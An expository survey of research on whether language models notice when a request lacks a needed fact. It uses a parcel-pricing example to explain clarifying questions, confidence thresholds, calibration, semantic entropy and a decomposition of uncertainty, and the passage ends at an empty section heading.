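# Can language models recognize when a task depends on context they were never given?

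## What it means for a task to depend on context the model was never given

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draw on what it learned in training and on its context, meaning the messages, files and tool results it has been given. Sometimes the correct answer to a request also depends on missing context, a fact that the user or their organisation knows but that was in neither the model's training nor its context. A model that overlooks the gap can still answer fluently and confidently, and may be wrong for a reason that has little to do with its capability.

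Suppose a user asks a model what it costs to send a parcel but does not give the weight. The carrier charges 6 euros up to 2 kg, 9 euros up to 5 kg and 15 euros up to 10 kg, and the model has learned this tariff exactly. The answer could still be 6, 9 or 15 euros. More information about tariffs would not narrow it down, but the user, who has the parcel, could settle it by giving the weight.

Researchers use example questions that leave out a fact needed to answer them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) asks how many eggs Janet has now if she had some and ate one.

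Li and colleagues also define when a problem is underspecified. They represent a problem as a set of variables, the values each variable may take, the constraints linking them, the values already given, and a target variable the user wants to know. The problem is underspecified if the constraints and the given values do not determine the target. In the parcel example, the variables are weight and price, the tariff is the constraint, and price is the target. Weights of 1, 3 and 8 kg all fit the information given to the model but lead to three different prices.

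Under this definition, a missing fact does not always matter. If the user adds that the parcel holds a single paperback, the model still doesn't know the weight, but every plausible weight is under 2 kg, so the price is 6 euros. The weight is no longer a material fact, meaning one whose value changes the correct answer or the best action.

### Five cases that look similar

| Case | Example | What would settle it |
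|---|---|---|
| Missing context | "What does it cost to send my parcel?" | The weight, which the user has |
| Ambiguity | "What does it cost to send 3 kg to Georgia?" | Word from the user: the country or the US state |
| A fact the model never learned | "What does the courier that opened last month charge for 3 kg?" | The courier's price list |
| A question nobody can answer | "What will it cost to send 3 kg in 2060?" | Nothing available today |
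| A false premise | "Why do parcels over 5 kg travel free?" | Telling the user that they cost 15 euros |

It is useful to distinguish these cases because they need different remedies. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's expected error into three parts. Clarifying the request removes one part, improving the model removes another, and the rest can be avoided only by abstaining (declining to give a definite answer). *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) makes a related split between limits of the model's capability, missing documents and ambiguous queries. False premises don't fit either scheme very well, because the user has added an assumption rather than left something out, and the model should challenge it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan,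 Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tests whether models do so.

Researchers often call a question answerable if anyone could answer it from the information available. The parcel question and the question about 2060 are both unanswerable in that sense, but somebody knows the answer to the parcel question. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish the two cases by asking whether further details would make the question answerable.

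Papers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Li and colleagues place ambiguity at the stage where a reader is working out which problem the user has posed, and underspecification after it, when the problem is clear but a value it needs is missing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *LHAW*. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), however, counts words with several meanings or referents as one type of underspecification. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, treat missing and ambiguous information as separate categories and add a third, contradictory information, as when two sources disagree about whether administrators have a special privilege.

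Philosophers of language would side with those who separate ambiguity from missing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with three sisters who says she is going to visit "one of my sisters". The listener doesn't learn which sister, but the phrase has a single clear meaning. Similarly, "parcel" has the same meaning whether the parcel is heavy or light.

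Still, one can describe any ambiguity as a missing fact about what the user meant. Vashurin and colleagues do roughly this, treating the written request as only partly revealing the user's full intention. This is tidier for some purposes, but it hides a difference in how easy ambiguities and other missing facts are to notice.

### Why an absent fact is harder to see

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that ambiguity tends to be apparent, because the competing readings are in the request, whereas a withheld fact leaves no such trace. A reader who knows of both places called Georgia can see that the word is ambiguous. The parcel question contains no such word. To notice the gap, a reader must know the task well enough to realize that the price depends on weight, and then see that the question doesn't give the weight. A model that wrongly believed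 the carrier charged a flat rate would have no reason to look for it.

A model can also fill in the missing context by assuming a typical value without saying so. Huang and colleagues point out that in a long exchange, an assumption from an early turn shapes every later turn and may become visible only in the final answer, or not at all.

People who write requests cannot be relied on to include all the context a model needs. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), they often leave out what seems obvious to them. Someone holding a parcel, for example, may not think to state its weight. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared researchers' first queries to deep research agents, which search the literature and write long reports, with the researchers' later rewordings. They sorted what the first versions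 lacked into scope (a period, a place, a population), preferences about the answer, and exact terminology, which a newcomer to the subject may not know.

People also fail to notice when they lack relevant information. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) describes a driver who honks at a car stopped at a stop sign, until a mother with a stroller comes into view in front of it. Both drivers agree that they shouldn't run over pedestrians, but the one behind lacked a fact and never considered that one might be missing. *The Severance Problem* (2026) describes two layers of similar unawareness in language models. The model may lack a fact about the user's health, for example, and also lack any representation that the user has a health situation. The paper proposes an explicit outline of what any person has, such as a body, a history and several roles,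 to turn unknown unknowns into known ones. Similarly, a parcel form with a box marked "weight" would show that the weight is missing. The way models process input may add to the difficulty, if *AbsenceBench* (2025) is right that attention, the operation by which a model relates parts of its input to one another, struggles to represent absence.

### Where the missing fact may be

Some tasks depend on facts that people know but haven't written down. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dispatcher who asks for the day's delivery routes but doesn't mention that one driver must be back by 10:00. The deadline isn't in the records, so an agent (a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools) can learn it only from the dispatcher.

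The model can look up other facts that the request leaves out. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, imagine a manager whose agents each handle a purchase. A specification missing from the instructions may be in earlier orders, just as a programmer's intention may be clear from the tests, or a traveller's preferences from old emails. Strictly speaking, a parcel weight in a file the model can open is not missing context, though the request alone looks the same whether or not the model has access to the weight.

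Records can also be out of date. *STALE* (2026) includes a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin while the assistant's stored memories still contain the old city. In the parcel case, the shop's system might list an order at 1.8 kg when the user has since added a second item, raising the weight to 2.3 kg and the price from 6 to 9 euros. This is arguably the worst kind of missing context, because the record includes a weight and so looks complete.

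Only some gaps, then, call for a clarifying question, a question put to the user to obtain a missing fact or settle a reading. The fact has to be material, somebody has to know it, and the model has to be unable to get it more cheaply elsewhere. Questions have a price: Pu and colleagues list the interruption, the delay while work waits for a reply, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much. Searching has a price as well, and it may fail. Wang and colleagues model this with two numbers: $p$, the probability that the fact is in the records at all, and $\alpha$, the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

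$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

Each failed search makes it more likely that the fact was never on file. With $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30, the second (after one failure) with 0.17 and the third with 0.08. At some point, asking the user becomes more worthwhile than searching again, even though it takes their attention. Asking early can also help, since the agent can work on other parts of the task while it waits for an answer.

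### What a model can do about a gap

Faced with the parcel question, a model has six broad options:

- **Answer silently:** "It costs 9 euros."
- **State an assumption:** "Assuming it weighs about 3 kg, 9 euros."
- **Answer conditionally:** "6 euros up to 2 kg, 9 up to 5 kg, 15 up to 10 kg."
- **Look the fact up:** open the order record, find the weight, then give the price.
- **Ask:** "How heavy is it?"
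- **Abstain:** "I can't tell you the price."

Real responses can combine these options. A model may give a price based on an assumed weight and ask for the actual weight in the same message. Models also differ in when they ask. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, record whether an agent asks before its first answer, after it, both or never. Some studies also group together options that the list separates. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that doesn't answer directly as abstention, including one that raises caveats or seeks clarification. "How heavy is it?" and "I can't tell you" therefore earn the same credit, although only the question helps the user get a price for the parcel.

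An answer that doesn't mention the missing context is difficult to score because it is sometimes right. A model that always answers 6 euros will be correct for every light parcel. Trinh and colleagues criticize tests of coding agents for the same reason: a lucky guess at a missing requirement scores as well as asking about it.

### Noticing, identifying, acting

To handle the parcel question well, a model has to notice that something it needs is missing, identify what would fill the gap, and act on that by choosing a suitable response and then using whatever it learns. A single success rate does not separate these three abilities.

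Noticing a gap, identifying it and acting on it can each fail while the other two succeed. A model that replies "Please give me more details" may have noticed a gap without identifying it. One that asks what colour the wrapping is has misidentified what is missing. One that writes in its working notes that the weight is unknown, and then tells the user 9 euros, has noticed and identified the gap but failed to act on it. Someone who reads only the final "9 euros" cannot distinguish this last model from one that never noticed the problem. A reader can also make the reverse mistake of crediting a model with noticing a gap when it asks about weight out of habit, in every conversation, including those where the user has just given it.

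A model notices a gap, in the sense that experiments can test, if its output or internal state differs reliably between requests that lack a needed fact and otherwise similar requests that include it. "Notice" in this sense need not imply anything about awareness.

### The basic measures

In a hypothetical set of 100 parcel requests, 40 lack the weight. A model asks for the weight in 50 requests, 30 of which lack it. Recall is the share of real gaps that the model caught, 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of its questions that were warranted, 30 of 50, or 60%. Either figure alone is easy to inflate. For example, a model that always asks has 100% recall but 40% precision.

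Many studies therefore combine precision and recall in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low. Trinh and colleagues apply it to individual questions. In their example, an agent asks fifty questions and resolves four of a task's five gaps. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 8% and its F1 score is 14.5%.

Precision and recall require a yes-or-no decision, but researchers often have only a score, such as how unsure the model seems. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well that score separates incomplete requests from complete ones, without requiring a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen incomplete request scores higher than a randomly chosen complete one, with ties counting half. If three incomplete requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two complete ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the incomplete request scores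 higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A high value means that a usable cut-off may exist, but AUROC doesn't measure whether the model changes its behaviour at that cut-off.

A probe is a simple classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, trained on a model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers record the activations for many requests they have labelled complete or incomplete, train the probe on them, and test it on requests it has not seen. If it succeeds, the activations carry information that separates the two groups, but the model may not use that information when it writes its answer. The probe may also be detecting a superficial difference rather than missing context, since requests with the weight removed are shorter and contain fewer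 digits.

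## The view that a confidence score is enough

On one view, missing context needs no special treatment because it is a kind of ordinary uncertainty. If the parcel's weight is missing, several prices remain possible. A good model should spread its probability over them, which lowers its confidence in any single price. A rule that lets the model answer only when a score passes a threshold will then keep it from guessing. This is called selective prediction, and the score is usually the model's confidence.

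Suppose that 70% of parcels weigh under 2 kg, 20% fall in the next band and 10% in the last. A model that has learned the tariff and these shares can average over the weights $w$ that the parcel might have:

$$P(\text{price}\mid\text{request})=\sum_{w}P(\text{price}\mid w)\,P(w\mid\text{request}).$$

This gives 6 euros a probability of 0.7, 9 euros 0.2 and 15 euros 0.1. The model's best answer is "6 euros", with confidence 0.7. The model gives this answer if the threshold is 0.6, but not if it is 0.8.

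In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) classify underspecified prompts as a source of uncertainty that even a "perfect model" cannot resolve. Defenders of the confidence view can accept this, because a perfect model that couldn't work out the weight could still report exactly how much doubt the missing weight leaves about the price.

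The view is also attractive in practice because nobody has to list the facts a task requires. In the paperback example, the model assigns nearly all the probability to 6 euros, so it answers. Its confidence falls only when the missing fact could change the answer.

### Where to put the threshold

C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let a wrong answer cost 1, a correct answer 0, and abstaining some amount $c$ in between. Giving the most probable answer costs $1-\max_y P(y\mid x)$ on average, so a system should answer only when that is less than $c$:

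$$\text{answer if}\quad \max_y P(y\mid x) > 1-c,\qquad\text{otherwise abstain.}$$

In the parcel example, the expected loss from answering "6 euros" is 0.3. Abstaining has a lower loss if the threshold is 0.8 ($c=0.2$), but a higher one if the threshold is 0.6 ($c=0.4$). The carrier or its customers have to choose between these thresholds by deciding how bad a wrong price is compared with no price.

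Chow also proved that the error rate and the abstention rate each move in one direction as the penalty for abstaining increases, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) recounts. Later work describes this as a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and risk, its average error on those cases. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives these definitions and traces them to Chow's rule.

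In the earlier set of 100 parcel requests, 40 lack the weight. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time when it has the weight and 70% of the time when it doesn't, and its confidence matches those rates. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, it answers only the 60 complete requests and gets about 1% of them wrong. At 0.6, it answers all 100 and gets 12.6% wrong, with nearly all the errors among the incomplete requests.

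Chow assumed that the system has the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that it usually doesn't. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns against applying the rule to confidence scores estimated from data, and a language model's confidence is such an estimate.

### Setting the threshold from data

One remedy is to treat the score only as a ranking and to find the threshold by experiment. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, do this in four steps, using an uncertainty score on which lower is better:

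1. Run the model on a calibration set, a separate collection of questions with known answers. Record each answer's uncertainty score and whether the answer was wrong.
2. Fix a list of $K$ candidate thresholds in advance. For each threshold $t$, count the answers $n(t)$ that would pass, and compute the share of them that are wrong, $\hat R(t)$.
3. Add a margin to that share, since a low error rate could be luck. The simplest version gives the upper bound $B(t)=\hat R(t)+\sqrt{\ln(K/\delta)/(2n(t))}$.
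4. Choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is no higher than $\alpha$, the error rate the user will tolerate. If no threshold qualifies, report that the target is out of reach.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the procedure either returns no threshold or returns one whose true error rate among accepted answers is at most $\alpha$. Suppose there are 10 candidate thresholds, $\delta$ is 0.05, and one threshold accepts 500 answers, of which 25 are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the upper bound on the true rate is 12.3%, so the threshold fails a 10% target. With 100 errors in 2,000 answers, the bound falls to 8.6% and the threshold passes. Dong and Shinnou also use an exact binomial bound, which is tighter, at about 8% for the smaller sample.

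They tested the method on seven models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B gets 16.8% of questions wrong when it answers all of them. With a 5% target and the exact bound, it answered 66% of the questions and got 4.4% of those wrong. With a 10% target, it answered 87% and got 9.2% of those wrong. For Vicuna-7B, which gets 41% wrong when it answers everything, the procedure found no threshold for the 5% target in any of 100 random splits. Vicuna-13B slightly exceeded the 5% target, averaging 5.5% wrong in the 14 splits that produced a threshold. They scanned every observed score without the correction for multiple thresholds, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover these experiments.

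The guarantee has a bigger problem with missing context, because it covers the average over all accepted answers. If 50 of 1,000 parcel requests omit the weight and a model confidently replies "6 euros" to all 50, about 15 of those replies are wrong. They add only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate, so a 5% guarantee could hold while 30% of the customers who forgot the weight got a wrong price. The guarantee also assumes that future requests resemble the calibration set, so it no longer applies if users begin to leave out more.

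### Measuring the spread of answers

Selective prediction needs a confidence score, and the probabilities a language model assigns to its words can be misleading as one. "6 euros" and "It will cost you six euros" are different strings, so the model splits probability between them even when its likely answers all give the same price. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* to measure uncertainty about meaning instead. Dong and Shinnou use it as their main score.

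*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out the calculation. The researcher samples several answers to the same question, groups together those that imply each other, and adds up the probability of each group $c$. The entropy of the groups is

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,\ln p(c\mid x).$$

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a simpler version that replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples, so it works without access to the model's probabilities. If a model answers the parcel question ten times and gives 6 euros seven times, 9 euros twice and 15 euros once, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 1.10 if the three prices were equally common and 0 if all ten answers agreed.

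### What the view depends on

A confidence score is enough only if the model spreads its probability across possible answers instead of concentrating it on a default, and if stopping is the right response to every kind of uncertainty.

Suppose a model has picked up the idea that parcels cost 6 euros and gives that price ten times out of ten. Its confidence is 1.0 and its semantic entropy is 0, so it passes any threshold, yet it is wrong for three parcels in ten. Defenders of the view reply that this is a calibration fault that researchers can fix. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so answers given with confidence 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

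Calibration in this sense turns out to be too weak. In the set of 100 requests, the model is right 87.4% of the time overall. If it reported a confidence of 0.874 for every request, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same with and without the weight. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, make this point precisely. They take several versions of each problem, with different evidence included, and split the squared error of the confidence $c$ as an estimate of the true success rate $p^*$:

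$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-p^*)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_i\big[(\bar c_i-\bar p^*_i)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\frac{1}{2m_i^2}\sum_{s,t}\delta_{st}^2\Big].$$

Here $\bar c_i$ and $\bar p^*_i$ are averages over the $m_i$ versions of problem $i$, and $\delta_{st}$ is the gap between the change in confidence and the change in success from version $s$ to version $t$. Reporting a confidence of 0.874 every time makes the first term zero but does not change the other. To catch missing context, a model has to lower its confidence when a needed fact is removed, by as much as its chance of success falls.

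### Calibration on incomplete inputs

There is some reason to expect language models to be calibrated without special training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that if a model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its training loss by shifting some of that probability elsewhere. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, should already have made that easy correction. In more than 650 evaluations, they found that models with only pretraining were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they answered directly. Further training on human preferences often made models overconfident, and step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on mathematics. More capable models were not consistently better calibrated. This weakens the defenders' case, because the assistants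 people use have had further training and often reason before they answer. The test questions were also complete, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models handle missing facts.

van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, removed information directly. He gave GPT-4o mini questions about 400 Wikipedia passages, cut each passage back in stages, and sampled ten answers at each stage. Entropy rose as the text disappeared. The share of samples giving the most common answer fell too slowly: among 148 questions chosen because they depended on the passage, it was still 0.52 when accuracy had dropped to 0.05. Entropy predicted accuracy only modestly better than this share did, and the sampling settings suppressed unlikely answers, which probably inflated the apparent confidence. The more serious finding for the confidence view is that for about 10% of the passages the model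 gave one consistent wrong answer once the text was gone. Asked what AFC stands for, without the passage about American football, it settled on the Asian Football Confederation. Neither score can catch such a case. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found the same tendency to commit to one reading across five models.

The evidence from medicine is harder to interpret. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) conclude that models' confidence changes little when clinical information is lost. But one of their two tests only adds a warning that details may be missing and leaves the case unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84% under these warnings, so there was no reason for its confidence to fall. The other test removes the correct option from a multiple-choice list rather than a fact about the patient.

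With ordinary test questions, nobody knows exactly how confident a model should be. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions about invented worlds, where the correct probability can be calculated. In one, a fixed rule decides whether a company defaults on its debts. The models aren't given some of the relevant facts, such as the company's cash buffer, so the correct probability is an average over what those facts might be, as in the parcel example. Of the 16 models tested, GPT-5.6 Terra did best on peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best in the other two worlds. Examples of past cases did not always help. On peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna's error rose from 0.20 with no examples to 0.41 with fifty, on a scale where reporting 60% when the truth is 30% scores 0.18. The models had to infer the rule as well as allow for the missing facts, so a poor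 score doesn't show which of the two they got wrong.

The best support for the defenders' reply comes from Li, Shung and Stadie's own experiments. They took medical cases and questions that require three Wikipedia paragraphs, and made versions with different parts of the evidence missing. They sampled ten answers to each version to measure how often the model succeeded, then trained the model so that its probability of choosing "answer" over "seek more information" matched that rate. Across four models, this cut the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and success rate, by 20% to 60%.

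Before training, confidence rose with every relevant paragraph, whether or not it made the question answerable. On questions where each step depends on the last, the model's confidence was 0.71 after the first two paragraphs, although it was right only 6% of the time. After training, its confidence at that point was 0.16, and it rose once the deciding paragraph appeared. Training only on complete versions of the questions worked less well, so the models seem to have needed practice with missing evidence. Some models were underconfident before training, including Kimi K2.6 and the largest Qwen model, which were underconfident on all three datasets.

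The training transferred only partly to new tasks. When Li, Shung and Stadie trained a model on medical exam cases and tested it on hospital admissions, it ranked cases better than before (AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.75), but its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. A threshold chosen for one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another. Models can learn to lower their confidence when evidence is missing, but someone has to supply incomplete examples of the right kind, with known answers.

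### When stopping is the wrong response

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score would not show whether a model lacks context or knowledge. A model asked for a shipping price might have confidence 0.7 because it was never given the parcel's weight, or because it has the weight but only half remembers the tariff. Chow's rule, which abstains when confidence is below a threshold, treats both cases the same, although asking the user would help only with the missing weight.

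*Why Don't You Know?* adds a case in which low confidence does not indicate a problem. A model asked to name an animal that lives in the desert may spread its probability over many correct answers. If $N$ answers are equally likely, each has probability $1/N$, so a confidence threshold may stop the model from answering even if it has learned them all.

Li, Shung and Stadie replace "abstain" with "seek more information", but this doesn't fully solve the problem. They count evidence as sufficient if the model succeeds with it, so a model that cannot solve a case even with the complete file would keep seeking information that doesn't exist.

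*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) suggests having a second model read several sampled answers and judge whether the uncertainty comes from an unclear question or from missing knowledge. Clarifying the question greatly reduced uncertainty in the cases attributed to an unclear question, but had little effect in those attributed to missing knowledge. A defender of confidence scores could use them to detect uncertainty and use a method like this one to find its source. That seems sensible, but it means the confidence score is not enough on its own.

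## The view that missing context needs its own measure

A missing weight and a half-remembered tariff can leave a model with exactly the same doubt about the price of a parcel. In both cases it may give 6 euros a probability of 0.7, 9 euros 0.2 and 15 euros 0.1, and in both cases the entropy is

$$-(0.7\log_2 0.7+0.2\log_2 0.2+0.1\log_2 0.1)=1.16\text{ bits}.$$

(This is the earlier figure of 0.80, computed with base-2 instead of natural logarithms.) Any score computed only from the answer probabilities, including confidence and semantic entropy, is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to decide whether to ask the user or look up the tariff. On this view, a model needs a separate measure of how much of its uncertainty comes from what the user left out.

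### Why the usual two kinds of uncertainty don't cover it

Statisticians already divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the result of an event's inherent randomness, such as the roll of a die, and epistemic uncertainty as the result of a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduced the distinction to many machine learning researchers. The usual explanation is that more data or a better model can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but nothing can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

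Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the standard formula for separating them:

$$H[y\mid x]=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y\mid x,\theta]\big]+I[y;\theta\mid x].$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the answer, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $H$ the entropy. The average on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the correct parameters, and counts as aleatoric. The mutual information $I$ is the uncertainty that learning those parameters would remove, and counts as epistemic. When the weight is missing and the model has no uncertainty about the tariff, all 1.16 bits are aleatoric. The formula therefore classes this uncertainty as irreducible, even though asking the user for the weight would remove it.

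The classification depends on what counts as the input. Liang and colleagues repeat an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in which two classes overlap when researchers measure one feature but separate when they also measure a second. Adding the weight to the parcel request has the same effect.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this becomes a practical problem with chatbots, because a chatbot can change its own input by asking. The doubt about the price is irreducible, and so aleatoric, given only the words exchanged so far, but it is reducible, and so epistemic, given that the chatbot could ask for the weight in its next message. Borrowing an argument from engineering, they suggest that the uncertainty could be called epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking. But this label can't help the agent decide whether to ask, because it depends on that decision.

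The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is problematic even when no context is missing. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models that predict opposite outcomes. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining models disagree, which makes it as high as possible here. Others define it by how many models remain, which makes it almost zero. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so the two estimates carried nearly the same information.

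They propose studying "underspecification uncertainties" separately, a category that covers doubt about which task the user wants and doubt due to missing information. A table of data has a fixed number of columns that might be blank, they point out, whereas a request could lack any of an unlimited number of facts. They would keep the older terms for other purposes, such as choosing which examples to train on. They make a good case for a separate measure but leave open how to calculate one.

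### Splitting the expected error into three parts

The three-part split of the expected error by Vashurin and colleagues supplies such a measure. They call the part that clarifying the request would remove specification uncertainty. The derivation needs these symbols:

- $x$ is the request as written, and $y$ is the correct answer.
- $z$ is the complete request the user had in mind, including the weight. The model doesn't see it.
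- $p(z\mid x)$ is the probability of each complete request, given the written one.
- $p_z(y)$ is the true probability of each answer given $z$, and $p(y)=\mathbb{E}_z[p_z(y)]$ is its average over the possible values of $z$.
- $q(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to each answer.

Suppose the model's loss is $-\log q(y)$, which is small when it gave the correct answer a high probability. Its expected loss is

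$$R(p,q)=-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)=H(p)+KL(p\,\|\,q).$$

$H(p)$ is the loss of the best possible prediction from the written request. $KL(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ is the epistemic part, the extra loss from using the model's probabilities $q$ instead. It is zero only if those probabilities are correct.

$H(p)$ still combines missing context with genuine randomness. To separate them, take the average divergence between the answer distribution for a complete request and the one for the written request:

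$$\mathbb{E}_z[KL(p_z\,\|\,p)]=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_y p_z(y)\log p_z(y)\Big]-\sum_y \mathbb{E}_z[p_z(y)]\log p(y)=H(p)-\mathbb{E}_z[H(p_z)].$$

The last step uses the fact that $p_z$ averages to $p$. Solving for $H(p)$ and substituting it into the expected loss gives

$$R(p,q)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[H(p_z)]}_{\text{residual aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[KL(p_z\,\|\,p)]}_{\text{specification}}+\underbrace{KL(p\,\|\,q)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

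Specification uncertainty is therefore the best achievable loss before the user supplies the missing context, minus the average best achievable loss afterwards. The residual aleatoric part is the uncertainty that remains even when the request is complete. The derivation assumes that the written request adds no information once $z$ is known, and that clarifying the request doesn't change the set of possible answers. Vashurin and colleagues prove the same result for every proper scoring rule, meaning any loss that a model minimizes on average by reporting the true probabilities.

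All three parcels in this table produce the same 70/20/10 distribution:

| Parcel | Residual aleatoric | Specification | Epistemic | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight missing, tariff known | 0 | 1.16 | 0 | Ask for the weight |
| Weight given, tariff half forgotten | 0 | 0 | 1.16 | Look up the tariff |
| Weight and tariff known, but the carrier draws the price by lot | 1.16 | 0 | 0 | Quote the odds or abstain |

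The 1.16 bits for the half-forgotten tariff are the model's estimate of the extra loss, averaged over the tariffs to which it assigns probability. If the true price is 6 euros, the actual extra loss is $\log_2(1/0.7)$, or 0.51 bits, but calculating that requires knowing the true tariff.

Specification uncertainty also reflects whether a missing fact affects the answer. For the parcel that holds a single paperback, $p_z$ always equals $p$, so the measure is zero. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the measure equals the expected rise in the chance of answering correctly after learning the missing fact. For the parcel without a weight, that chance rises from 0.7 to 1, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption is less than 0.3 times as bad as a wrong price.

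### Estimating the parts

Nobody can recover this split from past requests and prices alone. A record in which 70% of parcels cost 6 euros looks the same whether users left out their weights or the carrier drew lots. An estimate needs some account of what users might have meant, and Vashurin and colleagues get one from a language model:

1. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, writes five possible clarifications of the input.
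2. Each of several smaller models samples ten answers under each clarification. Every model then scores all the pooled answers under every clarification, and the researchers group answers with the same meaning.
3. Let $q_{k,m}$ be model $m$'s distribution under clarification $k$, $\bar q_m$ its average over clarifications, and $\bar q$ the average over models as well. The estimates are

$$\text{residual}=\operatorname{mean}_{k,m}H(q_{k,m}),\quad \text{specification}=\operatorname{mean}_m H(\bar q_m)-\text{residual},\quad \text{epistemic}=H(\bar q)-\operatorname{mean}_m H(\bar q_m).$$

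Suppose several models are asked to price a parcel without being told its weight, and different clarifications then give the weight as 1, 3 and 8 kg. Specification uncertainty is high if each model's price changes with the weight, while epistemic uncertainty is high if the models disagree about the price of the same 3 kg parcel.

In the experiment closest to missing context, Vashurin and colleagues took 1,000 passages, each with a question, and deleted the sentences containing the evidence for the answer. Accuracy fell from 87–92% to 31–36%, depending on the group of models. Specification uncertainty separated damaged passages from intact ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, while the other two parts stayed between 0.52 and 0.58. But entropy computed without clarifications did almost as well, at 0.73 to 0.78. Specification uncertainty had a clearer advantage on ambiguous trivia questions,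 where it reached 0.60 to 0.67 and ordinary entropy was at chance.

For missing facts, the case for a separate measure depends more on distinguishing gaps from other problems than on detecting them. Ordinary entropy also predicted wrong answers to complete questions, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.84, so a high value could mean either that something was missing or that the model didn't know the answer. Specification uncertainty was a much weaker predictor of these errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.66 in five of six comparisons and 0.72 in the other.

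The measure also worked for spoken passages (0.77, against 0.74 for ordinary entropy) and for images with a larger or smaller part hidden (0.66 and 0.69 on two datasets, against 0.53 and 0.58). It does not require several models, since each of four models used alone reached 0.77 or 0.78 on the damaged passages, but a single model provides no estimate of the epistemic part. The imagined clarifications were a poor substitute for the missing text, as averaging over all five raised accuracy on the damaged passages only to 46–47%.

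The weak point is the model that writes the clarifications. For the passages, GPT-5.6 Luna first judges whether the text already supports an answer. If it does, the model adds nothing and specification uncertainty is zero. The score therefore partly records one model's direct judgement that something is missing, and that model is probably stronger than the ones answering. The formula measures how much a possible gap matters, but the clarifications have to identify the gap first. Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that too narrow a range of clarifications leads to an underestimate. In the extreme case, if no clarification mentioned weight, they would all lead to the same price and the estimate would be zero.

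### Asking an agent for two numbers

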